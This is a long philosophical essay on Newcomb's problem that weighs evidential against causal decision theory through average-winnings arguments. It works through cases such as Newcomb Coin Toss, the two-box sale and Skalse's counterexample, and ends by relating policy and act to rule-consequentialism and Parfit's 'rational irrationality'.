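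Chloe tries letting people choose at random, with a probability that makes both options look equally good. For the doors, this means choosing each one 50% of the time. But Erica points out that if the predictor can foresee the result of the random choice, Chloe will still find the money only 20% of the time. Chloe then suggests comparing strategies as if nobody were predictable.

Erica answers with another game, in which the player takes one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected the player to take X. The predictor is 90% reliable. Chloe's calculation tells her to take X with probability 7/8, because X then holds the money 20% of the time and both envelopes seem to be worth $20. In a real series of games, she would average $11.25 per game, while Erica would take Y every time and make $20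 per game. Chloe wants to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her long run. Erica replies that this would be true only if the predictor were unreliable, and Chloe knows that it isn't.

Chloe therefore stops looking for a single long run in which to compare the two of them. Each person can be judged in her own long run, she decides, but by the wealth her choices create and not by the wealth she ends up with. She measures how much an act A squanders by subtracting what it earns from what the alternative would have earned:

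CL(A) = CER(not-A | A) − CER(A | A).

Her final proposal is that an act is irrational if it squanders more than the alternative. A negative amount squandered means the act adds wealth.

| Game | Act | Average earned | What the alternative would have earned | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Take one | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| | Take both | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors | Open either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
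| Envelopes | Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| | Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

This solves the problem with the doors. A player squanders $60 whichever door she opens, so neither choice is worse. It also keeps Chloe's verdict about the boxes. She compares Erica to an heir whose fortune is little evidence of how well he invests, because most of it came from his father.

Erica wonders why they can't just look at how much each person's fortune grew. Chloe asks her to imagine that the predictor had paid the contents of the opaque box into their bank accounts the day before, without letting them check. They would then only decide whether to take the transparent box. Erica agrees that this is the same problem in all relevant respects, and that she would still leave the thousand. But in this version Erica's fortune would not grow after her choice, and Chloe's would grow by $1,000. A measure that depends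 on the date of a bank transfer can't be the right one, so Chloe prefers to compare what each person has with what that person would have had by choosing differently.

This argument is a good one against Erica's measure, but it doesn't force her to accept Chloe's. Erica replies that leaving the thousand is evidence of the million whenever the predictor pays it, and that this is enough to give her credit for the million. Chloe finds this reply very hard to understand. But to calculate the wealth an act creates, we have to ask what the other act would have brought in the same state, and anyone who accepts that as the right question is already close to accepting CDT. Schwarz's diagnosis therefore applies to Chloe's measure as well.

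The proposal also has a drawback in the envelope game, where it requires Chloe to take X. She expects to make $10, and she knows that people who take Y make $20. Her explanation is that Erica, by taking Y, passes up an average of $90 in X, while Chloe passes up only $20 in Y. A two-boxer who finds this hard to believe can still give the opportunity reply in Newcomb's problem, because nobody who takes both boxes could have got more from the boxes in front of her. But in the envelope game, someone who takes X and finds it empty could have had $20.

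## Cases where average winnings favour a different theory

If foreseeably higher average winnings show that a choice is rational, they should do so whichever theory the winners follow. Several philosophers have therefore looked for games in which followers of EDT foreseeably earn less than followers of CDT. A one-boxer who relies on the averages in Newcomb's problem would have to give up EDT in those games, or explain why the averages matter in one case but not the other.

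### Baseball bets with a warning

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, imagines an evidential decision theorist called Mary who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of the games. For each game, she must pick one of two bets. Betting on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and betting on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no other information, she would bet on the Yankees, since that bet has an expected gain of $0.70 and the other has an expected loss of $0.70.

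But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

| | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Result when she hears "you will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| Result when she hears "you will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |
| How often she hears "you will win" | 90% | 10% |
| Average per game | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

Whichever announcement Mary hears, the Red Sox bet has an evidential value $1 higher than the Yankees bet. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist does not treat the announcement as evidence about who will win the game, and so remains 90% confident in the Yankees, bets on them every time, and gains an average of 70 cents.

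This is Simpson's paradox again, but here it is the evidentialist who does better after each announcement and worse overall.

She can answer that Mary, unlike a player in Newcomb's problem, knows which row of the table she is in, a reply Schwarz attributes to Ahmed. Given what Mary has heard, the Red Sox bet has the better foreseeable return. Wells agrees that the example fails, although he rejects EDT. EDT never recommends a bet that Mary expects to do worse at the time. Before the announcement, she expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, and EDT recommends backing the Yankees. After the announcement, she expects the Red Sox bet to do better, and EDT recommends it.

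Ahmed and Price object to the population over which Arntzenius averages, and they also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on Michael Dummett, who thought that someone could not coherently believe that her act brings about an earlier event if she could find out, independently of what she intended to do, whether that event had happened. A related difficulty arises in Mary's case. Suppose she hears that she will lose and is still free to make either bet. Whichever team she backs, the other is certain to win, so she seems able to pick the winner of the game. This is hard to reconcile with her belief that the Yankees win 90% of the time whatever she does.

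The causalist's gain is also doubtful. Arntzenius assumes, as he notes, that the causalist has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Wells drops this assumption. After hearing "you will lose", a causalist should back the Yankees only if he is still more than two-thirds confident that they will win. But if he expects to back them and knows he will lose, he should conclude that the Red Sox will win, and so he should switch. Once he expects to back the Red Sox, he should switch back to the Yankees for the same reason. Wells also adds an option to pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Both the evidentialist and a causalist who knows his own theory would pay it, and they would then make the same bets and the same money.

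The baseball bets therefore don't refute EDT. But they show that one-boxers need to restrict which averages count, because anyone who watched Mary for a season would see her lose money by following EDT.

### A box whose contents depend on a coin

Wells wanted a game without these faults. He starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before a decision. But even after paying a fee, evidentialists end up richer on average than causalists, so this game can't support an average-winnings argument against evidentialism.

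In Newcomb Coin Toss, the predictor has no influence over the money. As in Coin Toss, a fair coin has put a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box that the player can take for free or buy for $3,000. After the coin has landed, the predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and then sets a light:

- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free.
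- The light is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to buy it.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

The player can look at the light at no cost, or she can pay $2,000 to make her choice without looking.

EDT makes the seemingly absurd recommendation that anyone who sees that the light is on should buy a box she could have for nothing. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and in that case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. If she takes it for free, the chance that it holds the cheque is only two in three.

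| Light | Chance of a cheque if she buys | Chance of a cheque if she takes it for free | V(buy) | V(take for free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 2/3 | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | 1/3 | 0 | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, buying the box comes out $333 ahead. Before she looks, her choice is no evidence about the coin, so she expects to lose $2,000 if she buys the box and gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. She knows that she will buy it if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. A causalist doesn't pay the fee and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, so he gains an average of $1,000 each time and would steadily make money by playing every month, while she would steadily lose it.

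The game depends on a very accurate predictor. Wells's calculations assume 99% accuracy, but below about 97%, EDT also recommends taking the box for free after looking. At 90%, for example, the evidentialist would have no reason to pay the fee, and the two theories would agree.

With a good enough predictor, though, Wells thinks the evidentialist cannot give the opportunity reply. The coin gives everyone the same mixture of cheques and bills, and she could have had $2,000 more from any box she received. (She could avoid the loss by binding herself in advance to take the box for free, but Wells assumes that she can't.)

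Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example. In each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which the two groups have the same opportunities and followers of CDT end up poorer.

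Taking the two choices separately shows how this reply might work. Whether someone should pay the fee depends on what she expects to do if she looks. If she is sure that she will buy the box, she should pay the fee now under both EDT and CDT, and if she is sure that she will take it for free, she should keep her money under both. Among people who have seen the light on, those who buy the box do $333 better on average than those who take it for free, and the same is true among people who have seen it off. So the evidentialist does no worse at either step than a causalist with the same beliefs, and only the two choices together cost her money.

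Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept this criticism of Wells even though they reject EDT. Weatherson does not accept it, because followers of EDT and CDT also bring different beliefs to Newcomb's problem.

### Weatherson's coin and signal game

Weatherson also describes a game that avoids this dispute. The player sees how a fair coin lands, but the predictor doesn't. The player then announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the predictor forecast what she would announce on heads and what she would announce on tails. The forecast is almost always right, and the predictor uses it to interpret her announcement. If it expected the same announcement either way, it guesses at random, whatever she then says. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

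| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should say "Up", because it pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing. On tails, the expected payoff depends on what the predictor expected the agent to say.

| Announcement on tails | Predictor expected "Up" on tails | Predictor expected "Down" on tails |
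|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

The 34 is the average of 40 and 28, because a predictor that expected her to say "Up" either way learns nothing about the coin from hearing it. If it expected "Down" on tails and hears "Up", it wrongly guesses heads, and she gets 40.

EDT recommends "Down", because the forecast is very probably correct and a correctly forecast "Down" pays 44, while a correctly forecast "Up" pays 34. Neither announcement dominates the other, so the dominance principle that causalists share doesn't settle the matter. Weatherson counts four families of causal theory that treat such cases differently. One family agrees with EDT. Another permits either announcement, and a third makes the answer depend on how likely the player thought each announcement was when she began to deliberate. The fourth, which includes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's theory, compares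 the sums of the rows. "Up" totals 74 and "Down" totals 66, so Gallow's theory recommends "Up". The test of wealth creation that Chloe adopts in Gallow's dialogue also favours "Up". Choosing "Up" leads the player to expect a long run in which it earns 12 more than "Down" would have, while choosing "Down" leads her to expect one in which it earns only 4 more than "Up" would have.

The evidentialist's announcements always reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the predictor has to guess how the coin landed. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

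Ahmed's complaint about Wells does not apply here, because when the coin lands tails, every player believes that she would have said "Up" on heads and that the predictor knew this, whichever theory she follows. But an evidentialist has another answer, which we can see by averaging the winnings separately for heads and tails.

| Coin | Follower of EDT | Follower of Gallow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 | 220 |
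| Tails | 44 | 34 |
| Average | 42 | 127 |

The evidentialist does better on tails, the only case in which the two players choose differently. She does worse on heads, when both say "Up", because the predictor can tell from her announcement how the coin landed but has to guess after the other player's. She can say that she is poorer because of how the predictor treats people like her, not because she chose badly on either occasion. But this is a version of the opportunity reply, so it is an awkward defence for someone who rejects that reply in Newcomb's problem.

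Weatherson then replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable x. As long as x is above zero, both players make the same announcements as before. The evidentialist still averages 42, while the other player averages (108 + x)/4, so the evidentialist earns more on average if x is below 60 and less if it is above 60. But x is a possible payoff only when the coin lands heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do on tails. The ranking of the averages therefore depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the disagreement. Weatherson concludes that comparing average winnings shows which theory it would have been best to adopt in the first place. The average of 127 does not lead him to recommend Gallow's theory, because that theory earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem.

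### The ostrich case

Lewis objected that EDT endorses acting like the legendary ostrich, which hides its head in the sand to avoid bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think Newcomb's problem is a poor example because FDT also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to seeking good news. They offer a case in which EDT disagrees with both CDT and FDT.

Captors toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds watching a light. On tails, each flash is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1, and on heads these probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red. The captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red.

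In the simplest version, the answer depends on a dispute about what people should believe when they don't know what time it is. Some philosophers think that seeing a red light now tells John only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying makes no difference to his chances. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one flash bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice.

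Suppose he sees a dim red light. The probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay, but about 0.867 if he does, because this may be the second flash, and he may have rigged it himself. Under EDT he should pay, since a small reduction in the probability of torture is worth far more to him than a dollar. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his money, since nothing he does affects how the coin landed.

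It helps to imagine 2,000 captives who would pay and 2,000 who would not.

| | Would pay | Would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Captives tortured | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Captives who see a dim red light | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Captives tortured after seeing one | 945 | 900 |
| Share of those who see one | 86.7% | 90% |

Paying saves nobody. It only adds another 90 people to the group who see a dim red light, and half of those 90 will go free. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company for false migraine warnings so that each warning will be less alarming. (EDT wouldn't recommend paying for future false warnings, but it would count learning that one had paid for them in the past as good news.) The payers are tortured just as much as the others and have less money, so the average-winnings argument counts against EDT here.

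The evidentialist answered the baseball bets by restricting the comparison to people who have the same information. Here, that means comparing people who have just seen a dim red light, and among them the payers do fare better. The restriction therefore protects EDT again, but by counting an improvement that comes entirely from who is in the group. This seems to be a stronger objection to the restriction than anything in the other games, because the source of the improvement is obvious.

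Evidentialists might object to the loss of memory, but Isaacs and Levinstein say that the same problem arises for a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike. The tickle defence does not help either, because the probabilities depend on what John actually decides and not on any urge he could notice beforehand. They grant that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if it required choices to be ratifiable, but they reject this amendment, mainly because some problems have no ratifiable option.

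### The two-box sale

CDT also loses money in some cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no way to choose unpredictably.

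Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. At a price of $1, he loses an average of $0.25, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends not buying.

CDT does not. Write p₀ for his probability that the seller expected him to buy nothing, and p₁ and p₂ for his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box or the second. These add up to 1. The first box holds money unless she expected him to buy it, so he thinks it holds money with probability p₀ + p₂. For the second box the probability is p₀ + p₁. Adding the two gives

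(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. He must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding money. The causal value of buying that box is at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Walking away has a value of zero, so he should buy according to CDT. Once he has paid, he will take his purchase as evidence of the seller's forecast and agree with her that the box is probably empty.

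The sale resembles Gallow's game with two doors, in which the money is usually behind the door the player doesn't choose, except that the buyer can decline to play. This makes the opportunity reply much weaker. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that she never had the chance to win a million, but the buyer could have kept his dollar, as could everyone else, whatever the seller expected them to do.

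The buyer could still object that he loses money only in evidential expectation, which is one of the things in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage in which he loses money for certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and otherwise holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday the buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. He regards that purchase as an outsider would, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all of his money by refusing both offers.

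This resembles the fee in Newcomb Coin Toss, where an evidentialist pays to avoid a choice she expects to make badly. An evidentialist who knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the seller on Monday. So if different expectations about later choices make Wells's comparison unfair to EDT, this comparison is unfair to CDT for the same reason. This defence doesn't apply to the sale on its own, which involves only one choice.

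Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several other ways for a causalist to respond. One is to deny that anyone can predict him well enough, but a seller who predicts his choice correctly just 55% of the time can profit by putting between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she expects him to leave. People are at least this predictable in similar games. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds than it had lost after about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents. A computer program whose code the seller has read would be even more predictable.

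If the buyer could pick a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin strictly above buying the box that looks better, so some of its followers wouldn't toss it. A seller who saw him toss it could also empty both boxes. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't solve the problem, because without the coin none of his three options is ratifiable. If he expects to buy one box, he should prefer the other, and if he expects to walk away, he should prefer to buy.

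A more promising response is to drop the assumption that he has a single probability for each forecast. He might consider a range of probabilities, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second one is, and judge each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. He would then walk away from the sale. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that brings him $1,000 more on any probabilities in the range.

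Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It seems to be a serious problem for the formula for U, but it is less of a problem for two-boxing. Buying a box does better in some states and walking away does better in others, so neither dominates, and a person can refuse the sale without giving up the dominance argument. The sale is a good reason to revise CDT, but it doesn't show that the one-boxers' average in Newcomb's problem is a reason to take one box.

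### Elga's dialogue

People's reactions to these games depend partly on how an author presents them. Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) illustrates this with a short play in which a potential donor, Ms Neutra, visits two professors.

Professor Causey follows CDT and puts his finger in every electrical outlet he passes, getting a painful shock each time. The outlets scan the brains of people who approach and predict whether they will touch them. Someone predicted to touch an outlet gets a shock either way, but a slightly worse one if they don't touch it. Someone predicted not to touch it hears a pleasant melody if they do, and nothing happens if they don't. Causey is better off touching the outlet in either case, but the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Ms Neutra observes that the only people who get shocked are the experts in avoiding shocks.

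Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, then prepares to fire a stun gun at Ms Neutra for her own good. A device on the ceiling predicted last week whether Evidentia would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it immediately gave Ms Neutra 20 shocks. Evidentia doesn't know whether it did. She reasons that if she fires, Ms Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, 20. Ms Neutra remembers last week and offers to describe it, but Evidentia covers her ears, because once she knew what had happened she would see no point in firing.

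The averages favour EDT in both scenes. People who leave the outlets alone get no shocks, while Causey gets one at each outlet. Visitors whom Evidentia shocks suffer one shock, while others suffer 20. Many readers will nevertheless think Causey is foolish in the first scene and Evidentia in the second. A general respect for higher averages can't explain both reactions.

Later the device turns out to have scanned Ms Neutra instead, so she has to decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that firing would be rational and kind, but she hopes Ms Neutra won't do it, because she remembers her own week. An evidentialist can explain this by pointing out that the two women have different evidence, but it is still strange for someone to hope that a friend who wants only to help her will act irrationally.

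At the end of the play, the professors tell Ms Neutra that their situations are essentially the same and ask what rule would condemn them both. Elga agrees that the situations share a structure, but he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. He suspects that readers fail to take the stories as given. They may half believe that the outlets are ordinary and that the device is a smoke detector, and in that case both theories would condemn both professors. He concludes that a full defence of either theory must also explain why the opposite answer is tempting. If the outlets make the average-winnings argument seem more convincing, that may likewise be because touching an ordinary outlet really does cause a shock.

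### Whether any theory could earn the most everywhere

For any decision theory, Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for building a game in which that theory does worse than some rival. The player can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The player knows that the opaque box is empty if the chosen theory permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise.

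If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that requires taking the transparent box does at least as well and sometimes better.

If the chosen theory is EDT, an evidentialist who is sure that she follows it will treat taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits taking it, and so as evidence that the box is empty. She therefore takes the $1,000, while somebody who ignores EDT takes the opaque box and finds $2,000. The person filling the boxes only has to work out what EDT recommends, without predicting what anyone will do. Every player faces the same two boxes, so the opportunity reply is unavailable.

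Skalse discusses ways to resist the conclusion. One is to say that players who know which theories they follow have different evidence, and so don't face the same problem. But this would also rule out comparing a committed one-boxer with a committed two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. Another is to say that the theory is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. It would then be odd to say that the people who took the $2,000 chose wrongly, and Skalse suspects that this response also treats the two groups as facing different problems.

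If Skalse's game is a fair test, no theory earns at least as much as its rivals in every game, and one-boxers can't reasonably demand that one do so. They could make the weaker claim that in each game, a rational agent does whatever the players who can be expected to end up richest do. These games don't refute that claim, but someone who accepts it must also back the Yankees after hearing the predictor's warning and say "Up" when Weatherson's coin lands tails. She would then be a one-boxer who doesn't follow EDT. If she instead counts only what an agent could foresee from the evidence she has when choosing, her answers match EDT's again, but she must also tell John to pay his dollar.

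## Evaluating a policy and evaluating an act

Somebody who resolves to do whatever the richest players do is picking a policy, because a player's average depends on how she plays in general and how the predictor responds to that. An agent in a one-shot choice is picking an act. Causal decision theorists object that the average-winnings argument ranks policies and then draws a conclusion about an act. The argument they have in mind is this:

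1. Among the policies an agent might have for Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the highest expected utility ex ante, meaning as judged from a point before the prediction.
2. That policy prescribes taking one box here.
3. So taking one box here is rational.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, since neither premise mentions what makes an act rational. The argument also needs a bridge principle:

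*An act is rational if the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility prescribes it.*

Even this would only show that one-boxing is rational. To show that two-boxing is irrational, a one-boxer has to replace "if" with "only if".

A causal decision theorist can accept both premises, but she denies the bridge principle, because a policy can be valuable for reasons unrelated to the effects of the acts it prescribes.

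### A model with separate variables for theory and act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes Newcomb's problem with a set of equations, each of which gives the causes of one variable. Four of the variables matter here:

- D is the decision theory the agent follows.
- A is her act, which is 0 if she takes one box and 1 if she takes both.
- Y is the prediction, which is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.
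- G covers everything else the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education.

The agent's theory D influences her act A. It may also influence the prediction Y, because following a theory could affect her eye movements, body language or brain activity, which the predictor may be able to observe. G can influence all three other variables. But A doesn't influence Y, because the prediction comes first, and Y doesn't influence A, because the agent doesn't know what the prediction was.

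Write x for the small sum and z for the large one. The agent's winnings are

U = xA + z(1 − Y).

If we change her act from one-boxing to two-boxing and let everything else follow from its normal causes, A goes from 0 to 1 and Y stays the same, so her winnings rise by x, which is $1,000.

Changing her theory is different, because it can change Y as well. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory would bring the highest average utility. If everybody followed theory d, the average would be

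E(U(d)) = x × p(A(d) = 1) + z × [1 − p(Y(d) = 1)],

where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result. Followers of CDT always take both boxes, so p(A(CDT) = 1) is 1. Followers of EDT always take one if the predictor is accurate enough, so p(A(EDT) = 1) is 0. Subtracting one average from the other gives

E(U(EDT)) − E(U(CDT)) = zΔ − x,

where Δ = p(Y(CDT) = 1) − p(Y(EDT) = 1).

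Δ is how much a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. People earn more on average under EDT when Δ is greater than x/z, which is 0.001 with the standard payoffs, so the policy-maker should promote EDT if Δ exceeds that threshold. If the predictor would remain 90% accurate after the switch, Δ is 0.8 and people earn an average of $799,000 more under EDT.

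A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. If she were the policy-maker, she would promote EDT, because promoting a theory is an act, and in this model it causes the predictor to fill more boxes. But an agent facing the boxes can't change which theory she held when the predictor examined her. She controls only A, and whichever theory she held then, taking both boxes now brings her $1,000 more.

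Sjölander also proves a result that helps explain why the two rankings usually agree. If people's beliefs are accurate, and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their actions, then a population that follows CDT does at least as well on average as one that follows EDT. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition, because the theory also affects utility through the prediction.

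The first premise of the argument can also fail in this model, even when one-boxers are much richer. Suppose the predictor checks only for a certain gene and fills the box for anyone who carries it. Half the population carries it, 90% of carriers are inclined to take one box, and 90% of the others are inclined to take both. One-boxers and two-boxers then have their usual averages, but teaching people to take one box wouldn't give any of them the gene, so the predictor wouldn't fill any more boxes.

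| What the predictor responds to | One-boxers' and two-boxers' averages now | Average if everyone learned to take one box | Average if everyone learned to take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene | $900,000 and $101,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The theory a person follows | $900,000 and $101,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Someone who saw only the winnings couldn't tell these two predictors apart. The averages therefore support a policy of one-boxing only if we also assume that the predictor would remain accurate after people changed their policy.

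### Moral rules and the acts that fall under them

Moral philosophers have a long-running dispute with the same structure. Rule-consequentialists select moral rules by how good their consequences are, then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule-consequentialist. Berkeley stated a bridge principle for morality in 1712, when he wrote that we should frame a rule with the good of mankind in view, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

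Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, explained why one might accept such a principle in some cases. In his example, a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father answers that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge deals with the first kind of question by looking at what the man did, and a legislator deals with the second by considering what the law will do for society. Rawls thought that utilitarians, who judge institutions by the good they do, could therefore agree that a judge shouldn't jail an innocent man even when it would be useful.

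He applied the same distinction to promises. If someone breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole, we would wonder whether she knows what a promise is. People make promises in order to give up the right to decide later on such grounds, so that others can rely on them. The practice of promising does a lot of good, but it could not do so if it let everyone reconsider each promise on its merits. (Rawls allowed some excuses, including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.)

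Sjölander's policy-maker is in the position of Rawls's legislator. It is harder to find a counterpart to Rawls's judge or promiser in Newcomb's problem, because the agent holds no office and has promised the predictor nothing. Rawls could explain why a rule overrides the merits of the case because he was describing practices whose rules define what a judge or a promiser is doing. No such practice forbids someone alone with two boxes from taking the $1,000. His paper therefore gives us a good reason to keep the two questions separate, but no reason to think the best policy for Newcomb's problem binds anyone.

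A year later, Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, argued against the idea that rules have this authority. Suppose following a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases. It makes sense to follow it when we are in a hurry or suspect ourselves of bias. But if we have worked out the consequences, trust our calculation, and know that this case is an exception, Smart thought following the rule would be "superstitious rule-worship". In his analogy, sailors whose almanac gives their position correctly 99% of the time would be foolish to stick to it after a reliable calculation from the stars had shown it to be wrong.

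Two-boxers can make the same charge. They can say the agent would be foolish to follow a policy and leave the money when she has calculated that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But the comparison is inexact, because Smart's sailors have learned something that marks their voyage as an exception, while the agent has learned nothing that sets her apart from the other players. She knew before she entered the room that taking both would always bring $1,000 more, so if she takes one box, she can fairly say that she isn't ignoring new information.

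Another difference between the sailors' almanac and a policy of one-boxing favours the two-boxer. The almanac is useful because it is nearly always right about the voyage at hand. One-boxing leaves $1,000 behind on every play, whatever the boxes contain, and the policy is valuable only because of how the predictor responds to people who have it.

Smart's remarks about praise fit this feature of the problem better than his almanac does. He imagined a man who dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning man who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong judged by its consequences, but Smart would still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages courage and kindness, which usually do good. The predictor also rewards people for what they are disposed to do, though it does so before they act, and one can't infer from the reward that the act is a good one.

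Rule-consequentialists face a dilemma that also applies to the bridge principle. If the point of a rule is to do good, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when breaking it would do more good. Law (1999) rejects the defence that people who use rule-consequentialism get better results, because it confuses a criterion of right action with a decision procedure. A procedure can get good results without being a true account of which acts are right. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Brad Hooker, a prominent rule-consequentialist, as saying that most philosophers think the theory is a lost cause once its defender is committed to maximising the good. Hooker himself drops that commitment. Law grants that this escapes the dilemma, but thinks it is then difficult to say what justifies the rules.

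The one-boxer has the same problem, with money in place of the good. If she values her policy for the money it brings, she has to explain why she follows it when doing so costs her $1,000. If she follows it for some other reason, she can no longer argue from her average winnings. Her most natural reply is that someone who would take the $1,000 wouldn't have found the million. That is true if the predictor detects her disposition, but it concerns only the value of having the disposition.

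### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition but irrational to act on it. He was replying to David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it.

One of Parfit's examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat, but giving in may not save anyone, since the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him insane for a short time, and he takes it. The robber sees that threats no longer work and that the man can't call the police in this state. Taking the drug was clearly rational. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve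 them, and beats his children because he loves them.

Gauthier answered that these acts were rational too, since they convinced the robber that the man really was insane. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then has no good effects. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a state that was well worth being in. Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

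The robber responds to the man's insanity, just as the predictor responds to the agent's disposition, and neither responds to the costly act. A one-boxer will probably object that the cases differ, because the man could have been insane without burning anything, whereas a disposition to take one box leads to taking one box. If the predictor detects that disposition and never errs, an agent can't have the million without leaving the thousand. The one-boxer can then ask how it can be rational to want the whole package but irrational to carry out part of it.

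Parfit answers this with an argument he developed about nuclear deterrence. Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack, since the intention might prevent the attack, even if it would not be rational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit thinks "requires" is the wrong word, because the policy needs only the intention or disposition in order to work, and the acts are unwelcome side effects of having it. We can be glad of a situation in which somebody will perform these acts and still think the acts are irrational. Similarly, a patient may choose a treatment that is certain to make her sick without thinking that being sick does her any good.

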